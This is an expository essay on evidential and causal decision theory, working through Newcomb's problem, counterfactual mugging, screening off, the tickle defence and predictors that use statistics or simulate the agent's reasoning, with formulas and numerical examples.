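# Evidential decision theory and Omega's prediction: when a decision counts as evidence about a simulator

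## Evidential decision theory, Omega and the two problems

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a rule for choosing between acts according to how good the news would be that one had done each of them. Under its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by its expected effects and holds fixed the probability of anything the act cannot cause. The two rules nearly always favour the same act, because the acts that are evidence of a good result are mostly the acts that cause it. They can favour different acts when someone has already predicted the agent's choice and used that prediction to set up the situation.

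Much of the argument between the two theories concerns an imaginary predictor. Writers on the forum LessWrong call it Omega, a trustworthy being that predicts people's choices very accurately. In Newcomb's problem, the older of two puzzles about Omega, it has filled a box or left it empty according to what it expects the agent to do. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin and then asks the agent for money. It explains that if the coin had landed the other way, it would have paid the agent a much larger sum, provided it had predicted that the agent would pay when asked. Both puzzles raise the question of how much agents can learn from their own decisions about what Omega predicted.

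### The two formulas

An agent who follows EDT picks the act *a* with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, E) · U(o)

Here *o* is an outcome, a description of how things turn out that is detailed enough to cover everything the agent cares about. U(o) is the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. In puzzles about money, writers usually let utility equal dollars. P is the agent's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and the bar means "given". E is everything the agent knows at the moment of choice, so P(o | a, E) is the probability of the outcome given what the agent knows and that the agent does *a*. The sign Σₒ denotes a sum over all possible outcomes, here of each outcome's probability times its utility.

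Many textbooks leave E out of the formula because P already reflects what the agent knows. Including E makes it easier to see that the same act can have different values before and after an observation.

In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz applies the rule to a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing has a utility of 1 if the student studies and 5 if not, because the student has also had some fun. Failing has a utility of −8 if the student studies and −2 if not. The student is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without it. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study. It would be a mistake to skip studying on the grounds that, pass or fail, it is better to have had the fun, because that reasoning gives passing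 the same probability under both acts.

The idea of rating acts as news comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who based his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* on it. As Jeffrey explains in the later chapter *Decision*, an act in his theory is a proposition that the agent can make true, and its "desirability" is the utility the agent expects conditional on its being true. The same ranking includes propositions that nobody can make true, since people can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one without controlling the weather. Desirability is also called news value because it measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true. It is an average over the different ways the proposition could be true, weighted by their probabilities, so it depends on what the agent believes, as Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. Jeffrey saw no real difference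 between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, "for you make the news". Gallow quotes this reason in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* in order to dispute it.

Causal decision theorists think there is a difference. To state it, let K stand for a full description of the factors that the act cannot influence, such as the past, the weather, or a prediction that somebody made yesterday. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, follow Gallow in writing both theories in terms of K. In the notation above, with C(a) for the value that CDT gives an act, the two formulas are

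EDT: V(a) = Σ_K P(K | a, E) · Σₒ P(o | K, a, E) · U(o)

CDT: C(a) = Σ_K P(K | E) · Σₒ P(o | K, a, E) · U(o)

The EDT line is the first formula with the outcomes sorted by the value of K. The CDT line is the same except that it drops *a* from the first probability. Under EDT, supposing that the agent does *a* may therefore raise or lower the probability of K, even though *a* has no effect on K, while under CDT that probability stays the same. Other versions of CDT, including some that use the probabilities of "if I were to do this, that would happen" statements, all give equivalent advice wherever their background assumptions hold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

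The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein ultimately side with Lewis, but they spell out a decent reply: someone who wants to know how well things will go if they do *a* should look only at the possible worlds in which they do *a*, and the probability of K in those worlds is P(K | a, E). Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that Lewis needed a better example than Newcomb's problem.

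### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Omega has already predicted the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows this setup but not what the opaque box contains.

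| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick did not use the name Omega. He asked readers to imagine a being, perhaps from another planet, that had often predicted their choices and those of similar people. As far as they knew, it had never been wrong about theirs. He did not specify how the being makes its predictions, which could be by simulating the agent or by some other method.

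Let *r* be Omega's accuracy, the probability that the prediction is right given the act that the agent does, and suppose that it is the same for both acts. Then by EDT's formula

V(one box) = r × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

Taking one box has the higher value when 2,000,000*r* is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when *r* exceeds 0.5005. At an accuracy of 95%, taking one box is worth $950,000 and taking both is worth $51,000, but an accuracy slightly better than chance is enough to favor one box. Jeffrey called the predictor's great accuracy a red herring, because one-boxing has the higher value as soon as the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. Gallow makes the same point with a game show whose predictions are only 51% reliable and whose smaller prize is $10,000. The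 news value of taking one prize is $510,000, and that of taking both is $500,000.

CDT's formula needs a different probability. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is in the box, without any supposition about the choice. Then

C(one box) = q × 1,000,000

C(both boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000, whatever the values of *q* and *r*. Gallow shows that *q* depends on the agent's own expectations. The more confident the agent is of taking both boxes, the less likely the million looks and the lower the value of each option, but the difference between them stays the same. Perfect accuracy doesn't help the case for one box under CDT either. Even if Omega is certain to be right, an agent who takes one box and finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

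Each side has an argument that its supporters find nearly decisive. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so mostly leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. To argue for taking both, Schwarz imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would pay better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent may as well take both without looking for the signal. Schwarz reports that philosophers have reached no consensus after more than fifty years.

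### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which Omega predicts what the agent would have done. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. (Some later writers swap heads and tails.) Omega appears, explains these terms, and truthfully says that the coin came up tails. The problem is whether the agent should pay.

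Nesov specified the problem to rule out easy answers. Omega is always honest and can work out what the agent would have done in the situation that did not arise. Handing over the money changes nothing else in reality, and the agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot improve the agent's reputation or get it a better deal next time. The agent learns of the game and the result of the toss at the same time, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand that penalized refusal. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic, to rule out the idea that a copy of the agent is collecting the reward in another branch of a quantum universe.

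Seen from before the toss, and with Omega's prediction taken as certain to be right, being someone who pays looks like an excellent bargain:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent disposed to refuse has an expected gain of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying leaves the agent $100 poorer with nothing in return. An agent who follows EDT agrees to pay if asked before the toss but, on the usual reading, refuses after seeing tails.

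One reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday version. A lottery is down to its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf, picks the loser, and later asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel that they owe it to him. But another reader asked whether Bob would have handed over the winnings only if you were the sort of person to repay him for a losing ticket. Nesov's case depends on that link, which Omega's prediction creates. The idea may be a little older than the post, since another comment credits it to a philosopher named Korff, based on something Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007.

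### Correlation and screening off

Whether a choice is evidence about a prediction depends on probabilities, and a smoker thinking of quitting can illustrate two useful terms for discussing this. Suppose she believes that smoking does not cause lung cancer and that a gene inclines people to both, a hypothesis the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in the 1950s. The hypothesis is false, but the example only requires that she believe it. In Jeffrey's version, three in ten people like her have the bad form of the gene. Of those with the bad form, 90% go on smoking and 20% get cancer; of those with the good form, 50% go on smoking and 1% get cancer. Among people with the same form of the gene, smokers and quitters get cancer at the same rate.

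In a hypothetical group of 2,000 such people, 600 have the bad form and 1,400 the good form. Of the 600 with the bad form, 540 go on smoking, and 108 of them get cancer; 60 quit, and 12 of them get cancer. Of the 1,400 with the good form, 700 go on smoking and 700 quit, with 7 cancers in each group. Altogether, 115 of the 1,240 who continue get cancer (9.3%), against 19 of the 760 who quit (2.5%). Smoking is, in Jeffrey's words, "bad news for smokers but not bad for their health", since it is correlated with cancer but by hypothesis does nothing to their lungs.

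Now suppose a test shows that she has the bad form. Her probability of cancer is then 20% whether she continues or quits. The test result *screens off* the act from the disease, which means that, given the result, the act is no further evidence about whether she will get it. EDT's recommendation changes as a result. On Jeffrey's utilities, continuing has a news value 1.8 units lower than quitting when she doesn't know which form she has. Its news value is 4.2 units higher than that of quitting if she is certain she has the bad form, and 4.96 units higher if she is certain she has the good form.

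The same definitions apply to Omega. A decision is correlated with a prediction when the probability of the prediction, given everything the agent knows, differs between acts. A known fact screens off the decision from the prediction when, given that fact, the prediction is equally likely whichever act the agent chooses. In Newcomb's problem, looking inside the opaque box would screen off the decision, because the contents reveal what Omega predicted. An agent who follows EDT would then take both boxes. Schwarz includes an exercise on an odd consequence of this, which is that such an agent would pay the predictor £500 to keep the contents hidden.

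Subtler facts might also screen off the choice from the prediction. Some defenders of EDT, as Gallow recounts, say that an agent in Newcomb's problem already knows which way they are leaning, and that given this "tickle" of inclination, the final choice is no further evidence about the prediction. If so, EDT favours taking both boxes. Gallow doubts that agents will always have this knowledge, because people may not have access to their own beliefs and desires, may not know how these will lead to a choice, or may choose without reflecting at all. Both sides use the same formula for EDT but disagree about what belongs in E and how much the choice adds to it.

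Jeffrey came to suspect the puzzles themselves. He pointed out that if a problem specifies both how strongly acts predict states and how strongly states predict acts, it has already fixed the probability of each act, which the agent ought to settle by deciding. His complaint draws attention to where the numbers come from. The accuracy *r* used in the Newcomb calculation is part of the story about Omega, and EDT's formula has no term for predictors. Yet *r* carries no weight when CDT is used to choose between the boxes in the same story, so it seems that EDT must contribute something. Does EDT itself require that the decision be counted as evidence about the prediction, or does something else settle that?

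## When a decision is evidence about a prediction

An agent who follows EDT weighs each act by the probability of each prediction given that act. EDT doesn't specify those probabilities or whether they differ between acts. That depends on how the predictor works and on what the agent knows about the predictor and herself. She can therefore take one box from one Omega and both boxes from another, even if the two Omegas have been right equally often.

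Nozick didn't specify how the prediction is made, so anyone who wants to calculate the probabilities has to assume a method. Omega might use statistics on how people like the agent have chosen. It might detect a trait or inclination that affects the choice, or it might run a copy of the agent's reasoning and observe the result. An agent could learn which group she belongs to, or which trait she has, before she decides. It is much harder to see how she could learn the result of her own reasoning before finishing it.

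### A predictor that reads a trait

Suppose half the population has a trait, perhaps a gene. In Newcomb's problem, 90% of people with the trait take one box, and 10% of people without it do. Omega tests each person and puts the million in the opaque box if the person has the trait.

Of 1,000 people, 500 have the trait, and 450 of those take one box. So do 50 of the 500 who lack it. The probability that someone has the trait, given that they take one box, is therefore

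P(trait | one box) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the probability given that they take both boxes is 0.1. EDT's advice to an agent who knows these figures depends on what she knows about herself:

| What the agent knows | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Not whether she has the trait | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| She has the trait | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
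| She lacks the trait | $0 | $1,000 |

Although Omega uses the same test in both cases, an agent who doesn't know whether she has the trait takes one box, while an agent who knows takes both, whatever the test result. For the agent who knows, the trait screens off her choice from the prediction, so her choice gives her no further evidence about what Omega predicted.

Some philosophers think this pattern shows that she should have taken both boxes from the start. She would take both whether she learned that she has the trait or that she lacks it, so they see no reason to wait for the result. John Pollock argued this way in 2010 about a gene much like the trait here. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, agrees with him, but also quotes a reply from Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT. Ahmed says that the agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information.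 Her act is a symptom of what is in the box only until she gets it, so the right act may change.

Ahmed's reply is fair, but only as a point about EDT. EDT licenses the inference "better in either case, so better overall" only when the probability of each case is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Schwarz's student would be wrong to skip studying on the same reasoning. A causal decision theorist will answer that studying causes people to pass, whereas taking one box doesn't cause anyone to have the gene. This repeats the original disagreement, which the trait case doesn't settle.

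The 0.9 describes a population that chose for all sorts of reasons, and it may not describe people who have worked through the table. Suppose that everyone who faces the boxes follows EDT, accepts the figures and doesn't know whether they have the trait. Then they all take one box, whether or not they have the trait, so Omega is right only half the time and taking one box is worth $500,000. If a few people take both by accident, and the accidents are unrelated to the trait, taking both is worth $501,000. Anyone who follows EDT and learns the new figures will switch to taking both. Once everyone has switched, the choice is still no evidence about the trait, so nobody has a reason to switch back.

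Pollock arrives at the same average of $501,000 for rational people with the gene he describes. Neal objects that such people no longer face Newcomb's problem, since they can take both boxes without expecting the opaque one to be empty.

A weaker correlation could remain. Suppose nearly everyone takes one box, but 2% of people without the trait and 1% of people with it take both by mistake. The probability of the trait is then about 0.503 given one box and 0.333 given both, so the expected value of taking one box is about $168,000 higher. EDT needs a difference in probability of only a little over 0.001 to recommend one box. So the 0.9 would not hold among agents who reason alike, but EDT might still recommend one box, depending on who makes the mistakes.

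### What the participant must not know

In a paper published in August 2026, the statistician Neal gives thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. Many of them only settle details of the story. The participants are human, care only about the money and play once. The predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before the participant starts to deliberate, and she then has plenty of time and is free to change her mind. Its accuracy, R, is the same for people who take one box as for people who take both, and the participants know R.

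The participants also cannot all be perfectly rational. If they were, they would all make whichever choice is rational, and predicting it would take no skill.

The condition that matters most for EDT concerns the participant's own knowledge. Let B stand for everything she knows that could bear on how predictable she is. Then

P(prediction correct | one box, B) = P(prediction correct | both boxes, B) = R

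B might include the fact that she lives in Paris, or has a headache, or hated her decision theory course. It also includes what she knows about the predictor's method and how her deliberation is going, such as an early pull towards one box. None of this may give her a reason to think that the predictor is more or less reliable in her case than in general. (To allow for real life, Neal lets the probabilities differ from R by a small amount.)

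Without some such condition, R describes only the participants as a group, whereas EDT's formula uses the participant's own probabilities given everything she knows. The condition entitles her to substitute R for those probabilities. The agent who knows that she has the trait doesn't meet it. She is certain that Omega predicted one box, so she thinks the prediction is sure to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both.

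Knowledge of one's own plans can have the same effect. Neal imagines that half the participants use a random device that selects one box with probability 0.8, and the other half use one that selects one box with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, but can't foresee what the devices will do, predicts one box for the first half and both boxes for the second. It is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on the 0.8 device already knows the predictor expects one box, so her device's result gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

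### Predicting from statistics

Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal disagrees and describes predictors that would need only ordinary data about people, a lot of money and few scruples.

Neal starts from a game show that Viger, Hefer and Viger made up in 2019. A predictor named Cassandra is right 99% of the time. She has asked one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. The contestant's classmates have just scoffed at someone who took one box. She takes both and finds the opaque box empty. The story seems to make fun of people who take both boxes. Neal points out that the student could have worked out the result in advance, because Cassandra had only one fact to go on and the scoffing showed how philosophy students choose.

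If the student had just arrived from a career in military intelligence and had never heard what philosophers think about the problem, her own choice might be her best evidence of what philosophy students do, and therefore evidence of what Cassandra predicted. But it would not be evidence of either if she thought that former intelligence officers choose differently from other philosophy students.

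In Neal's general scheme the predictor sorts people into categories. Let w be a category's share of the population, q the share of its members who take one box, and p the probability that the predictor predicts one box for a member. Summing over categories, its accuracy is

for people who take one box: R₁ = Σ p·q·w / Σ q·w

for people who take both: R₂ = Σ (1 − p)(1 − q)·w / Σ (1 − q)·w

In his main example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that goes with the majority in each category is right about 73.3% of the people who take one box and 89.4% of those who take both. It can make these rates equal by predicting one box for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9% of the large one. It is then right about 77% of each group, which is the highest equal accuracy these categories allow.

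For a participant who doesn't know her category, EDT's formula gives a value of $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both. She might plausibly not know it if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. If she learns that she is in the small category, and knows the predictor's rule, she can be sure the million is there. If she learns that she is in the large category, the million has probability 0.139 whatever she does. In either case, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, as in the trait case.

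The most interesting case is a participant who knows her category but has little idea how its members choose. She can treat her own choice as a sample of one from that category. Neal calculates what she should believe if she starts out thinking any share of one-boxers in each category equally likely, then learns that the predictor is 70% accurate. If the two categories are the same size, her probability that the prediction is right is 0.7, whichever act she chooses. When one category contains 80% of people and the other 20%, the probability is 0.717 for someone in the larger category and 0.631 for someone in the smaller.

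She will also know things about herself that the predictor doesn't, such as whether she has read Nozick or has developed a headache while thinking. In one of Neal's calculations, a participant with a characteristic that only one person in five shares should assign a probability of 0.562 to the prediction being right. That is well below 0.7, but taking one box still has a clearly higher expected value under EDT.

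Neal's condition is much stricter than it needs to be for EDT and CDT to conflict. In his most lopsided example, the participant is in the smaller category and has definite opinions about how people choose. The prediction is right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. Neal counts this as a serious failure of the condition. But the probability that the million is there is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both, so under EDT taking one box is still worth $55,000 more than taking both.

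To collect the data, the predictor would have to persuade a sample of people that they were facing a real Newcomb problem with some stated accuracy, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past winners, and then watch them choose. Asking people about an imaginary problem isn't good enough, because they may choose differently when the money is real. If the results didn't support the stated accuracy, the predictor would try again with another sample and a lower figure. Neal expects this process to settle on an accuracy that holds among people who have been told about it. If he is right, this answers the worry about the 0.9 for ordinary people, who disagree about what to do, but not for a population of identical reasoners.

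A little experimental evidence suggests that people are predictable enough. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. The stakes were about a dollar, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. As Neal says, these figures are probably too high, because the rule was chosen and tested using the same 40 people.

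A predictor can even do without individual predictions. Suppose it makes the same prediction for every adult in Toronto, according to what most of them would do, and participants know only that the share who would take one box is either 80% or 20%. Someone who thinks these equally likely, and sees herself as a typical Torontonian, gets

P(most take one box | she takes one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

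and EDT favours one box, at $800,000 against $201,000. But everyone in the city finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than the people who take one. In the usual problem, defenders of one-boxing can point out that one-boxers mostly end up richer. Here they can't.

Neal concludes that taking both boxes is rational whenever the predictor relies on statistics. The choice and the prediction are correlated only because they share causes, and he thinks anyone who knew exactly what those causes were would take both boxes. The Toronto case is his best support, since EDT recommends leaving $1,000 behind on evidence that is only about what other people do. The case is part of a broader objection that EDT gives weight to too many correlations. But it does not show that EDT creates the correlation, since the participant's probability of 0.8 comes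 from her ignorance about her neighbours and her belief that she is like them.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells worked out the appeal to a "tickle" of inclination in the early 1980s, for cases like that of the smoker and her gene. His argument depends on four premises:

1. The gene, or other common cause, affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires.
2. The agent knows what her beliefs and desires are before she chooses.
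3. Among people with the same beliefs and desires, the choice is no further evidence about the common cause.
4. EDT uses the agent's probabilities given everything she knows.

If all four are true, the agent's choice tells her nothing new about whether she has the gene. She should then do whatever is better whether or not she has it, and EDT agrees with CDT. The smoker keeps smoking, and an agent facing the predictor that reads a trait takes both boxes.

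The last premise is part of EDT. The claim that the common cause works only through beliefs and desires is more open to doubt, because the cause might also affect how people reason. Nozick had already raised the possibility of a cause that influences which decision theory someone follows. Ahmed finds this absurd in any realistic version of the smoking case. People with the gene would smoke more even if they had never heard of it, and even where EDT and CDT agree, so the gene can't work by making people favour one theory over the other. Eells ruled out the possibility because he thought that rational people with the same beliefs and desires will use the same decision rule, whatever their genes.

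Neal replies that Eells's argument works only if everyone has reached the correct view of decision theory, and that intelligent people have disagreed about it for decades. He also offers a case that avoids Ahmed's point. Everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Interviews show that smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and desires, so the remaining explanation is that something that leads to cancer also influences which decision rule people follow, perhaps without their noticing. The urge to smoke gives people no evidence about this factor before they decide, so EDT seems to recommend not smoking.

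The story works only if people are rather ignorant of their own reasoning. Suppose 90% of people with Omega's trait follow EDT, 90% of those without it follow CDT, and the trait doesn't otherwise influence the choice. An agent who knows she follows EDT is already 90% sure that she has the trait. One box is then worth $900,000 to her and both boxes are worth $901,000, so she takes both. Knowing one's decision theory can therefore be a tickle too. Her choice remains evidence only if she is unsure which rule she is really using or how she will apply it.

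The tickle defence assumes that agents know their own beliefs and desires, which Gallow doubts. It works only to the extent that they do. If the gene gives someone a desire that she acts on but can't detect, lighting a cigarette may be her first sign of it. If she can feel the tickle, the defence succeeds, but Ahmed remarks that the case then no longer tests EDT against CDT, because the two theories agree.

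*Egan and Agents* takes a different approach, using an example from the philosopher Huw Price. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. He learns that a pre-migraine state makes people eat chocolate and later causes the migraine, so giving up chocolate won't help. Price defends EDT by questioning whether Coco would have probabilities that count against eating chocolate. The paper mostly grants that he would, but argues that they would mislead him. The thought "if I abstain, I am probably fine" is misleading if he is in the pre-migraine state, and "if I eat it, I am probably in for a migraine" is misleading if he isn't. He needs both thoughts to compare the two acts, and he knows that one of them is misleading. The paper proposes that in such cases he should pretend that the state is equally likely whichever act he chooses.

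This proposal gives the sensible answer, but it changes EDT. The probabilities stay unequal and Coco disregards them, whereas under the tickle defence they are equal once he takes account of his craving.

### A predictor that runs the agent's own reasoning

The tickle defence depends on a fact that the agent can know before she chooses and that makes her choice uninformative. If the predictor simulates her, there may be no such fact.

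Ahmed makes the essential point with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people, Alice and Bob, must separately decide whether to help each other or take a smaller sum for themselves. If they share only an inclination to take the money, Alice can notice hers, and her choice then gives her no further evidence about Bob. But suppose they share a way of deliberating whose outcome is partly a matter of chance. Alice can know her initial beliefs and desires, and her inclinations at every stage, and still not know what she will decide until she decides. Until then, as Neal quotes Ahmed, each possible decision is "indicative of a common reasoning process that concludes with it".

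Suppose an agent notices that she is leaning towards one box. If Omega predicts by reading her leaning at that moment, it has predicted one box, so the million is there whatever she does next, and EDT recommends taking both. Now suppose instead that Omega simulated her whole deliberation and is right 99% of the time, however her deliberation has gone so far. The simulated agent also leaned towards one box, noticed it, and wondered whether to switch, so if the real agent switches, the simulated one probably did too. Taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so EDT recommends one box even after she notices her leaning.

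The correlation still depends on the set-up. The simulation must start from the agent's actual state and give her the same things to react to. If a note reached only the real agent, she might have reason to think that her reasoning and the simulated reasoning differed. An unpredictable random device could also make them differ. If she saw the simulation's output, her choice would give her no further evidence about the prediction, just as if she had looked inside the box.

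Neal thinks that about 99.99% accuracy would require a simulation detailed enough to capture whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks, because a choice can depend on such events. He adds that a participant could not then be sure that she was not the simulation.

The prediction can also defeat the tickle defence in stranger problems. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and uses the agent's source code to predict the agent's behaviour perfectly. The researcher then writes to the agent asking for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The agent knows these rules. Once the message has arrived,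 paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one, so an agent that follows EDT pays $100 million rather than face a loss of $150 million.

Soares and Fallenstein say that Eells's defence doesn't apply here. Even if the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its decision is still evidence about the prediction, because the researcher has predicted the payment itself. The decision would stop being evidence only if the agent already knew whether it was going to pay.

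### An agent who is already certain

Knowing what one will do creates a problem of its own for EDT. The conditional probability in its formula is a ratio:

P(o | a, E) = P(o and a | E) / P(a | E)

If an agent is certain that she will take both boxes, her probability of taking one box is 0. The conditional probability of any outcome given that she takes one box is then 0/0, which is undefined. EDT therefore cannot rank the two options, so it doesn't endorse taking both boxes, even if her certainty is accurate.

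In a deterministic world, a detailed enough description gives probability 0 to every act the agent will not do, so EDT's conditional probabilities for those acts are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein think this is a serious flaw in EDT as an ideal account of good decisions. One remedy is to make the agent slightly uncertain about its own act, but they find this unsatisfactory because EDT's answer then depends on what would make the agent do the unlikely thing. In their example, an agent is almost sure to take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best option, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset. EDT may therefore rate the best option as worse.

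The same trouble arises in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure she will take one box, and Omega has simulated her reasoning without error. The remaining 0.1% might be the chance that she decides to take one box but her hand slips and she grabs both. The simulation left out the slip, so Omega will have predicted one box, and taking both yields $1,001,000, compared with $1,000,000 for taking one. Alternatively, the 0.1% might be the chance that her reasoning leads her to take both boxes. The simulated reasoning then led to the same decision, so taking both yields only $1,000.

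The two versions lead to opposite advice however close the 0.1% gets to zero, so shrinking it doesn't produce a single answer for a fully certain agent. The problem has to specify the cause of the unlikely act, as it did in the trait case, where the advice depended on whose mistakes were more common.

A defender of EDT can say that deliberation is for people who haven't yet made up their minds. *Egan and Agents* requires any agent who uses EDT to treat each option as a serious possibility, and Jeffrey held that agents should settle the probabilities of their acts by deciding. This reply is reasonable for an agent who becomes certain only when she decides, but less helpful for one who can work out her choice in advance, from a complete description of herself or from long experience of what she always does. Neal's condition has the same limit, since it also uses the probability that the prediction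 is right given each act. If the participant already knows that she will take both boxes, the probability that the prediction is right given that she takes one is undefined.

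## Counterfactual mugging before and after the coin is seen

In counterfactual mugging, the agent learns how the coin landed before she chooses, whereas in Newcomb's problem she learns nothing about the money beforehand. EDT's recommendation changes when she learns the result, while CDT's changes earlier, when Omega makes its prediction.

Nesov didn't say when Omega predicts what the agent would do, so suppose it does this before tossing the coin. It predicts whether she would hand over $100 on tails, writes "pays" or "refuses" on a card and seals the card in an envelope. It then tosses the coin and keeps it covered for a while before showing it to her. On heads, Omega opens the envelope and gives her $10,000 if the card reads "pays". On tails, it asks her for $100 and leaves the envelope shut. Suppose also that she is sure she is the real person, not a simulation Omega is running to make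 its prediction.

### Before Omega predicts

Before Omega has written anything, someone lets the agent bind herself either to pay on tails or to refuse. Omega will predict her conduct correctly with probability *r* in either case. Paying costs her $100 on tails and brings in $10,000 on heads if Omega gets her right. Refusing costs nothing, and brings in $10,000 on heads if Omega gets her wrong. So

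V(commit to pay) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × r × 10,000 = 5,000r − 50

V(commit to refuse) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − r) × 10,000 = 5,000(1 − r)

With a perfect Omega, the first line gives Nesov's $4,950. At 90% accuracy, committing to pay is worth $4,450 and committing to refuse is worth $500. Both commitments are worth $2,475 when *r* is 0.505, and paying is worth more whenever *r* is higher.

CDT gives the same figures, because Omega hasn't predicted yet and the commitment will influence its prediction. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an essay on why anyone would pay Omega, describes an early commitment as both a cause of a higher expected payoff and evidence for one. UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells agents to keep to the policy that looked best before they observed anything. At this stage it makes no difference whether an agent cares about what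 its commitment causes or what it is evidence for.

People can get into the same position without a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When she holds a low card, she is tempted to show it because that reduces her loss to zero. But Bob knows how she thinks, so if she shows her low cards, he will conclude that any card she hides is high. Each high card will then cost her a dollar, and her average loss will be 50 cents. If she visibly commits to never showing a card, Bob's honest answer is always one half, and she loses 25 cents every time.

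*Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, with the low card corresponding to tails. When Alice keeps a low card hidden, she loses 25 cents that she could have saved, and she gets the 75-cent benefit only in the case where she draws a high card.

The value of an early commitment depends on everything that might still happen. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a rival called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent must commit before she knows which one she will meet, the chance of meeting No-mega is *p*, and both always predict correctly. Committing to pay is worth 4,950(1 − p), and committing to refuse is worth 10,000p, so paying is the better commitment only if *p* is below about 0.33. Once she knows that she has met Omega, she can ignore No-mega, just as she can ignore heads once she sees that the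 coin landed tails.

### After the prediction, with the coin still covered

Now suppose that she gets the same choice a little later, with the card already in its envelope and the coin still covered. Let *q* be her probability that the card reads "pays", without any supposition about what she will choose. CDT's values are

C(commit to pay) = 5,000q − 50

C(commit to refuse) = 5,000q

Refusing is better by $50 whatever *q* is, because she can no longer influence the card and a commitment to pay only adds an even chance of losing $100. The same argument supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. EDT's values are the same as before Omega predicted, 5,000*r* − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − *r*) for refusing, since the probability that the card reads "pays" is still *r* if she commits to pay and 1 − *r* if she commits to refuse. EDT therefore still recommends paying, although her commitment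 is now only correlated with the prediction and can't affect it.

That assumes Omega foresaw the offer. If Omega wrote the card expecting her to have no chance to bind herself, her choice may not be evidence about what the card says. In that case, the probability that it reads "pays" is *q* whichever commitment she makes, and EDT and CDT both imply that she should keep her $50. So the stated accuracy has to cover the kind of choice she is making, as in the cases where a note or a random device separated an agent from her simulation.

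The theories also differ for agents that can rewrite their own decision procedures. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent following CDT would modify itself, if it could, to do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the modification, but not in those that have already begun. They give the example of a researcher who has a copy of an agent's original source code. After the agent has had a chance to modify itself, the researcher decides whether to release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay.

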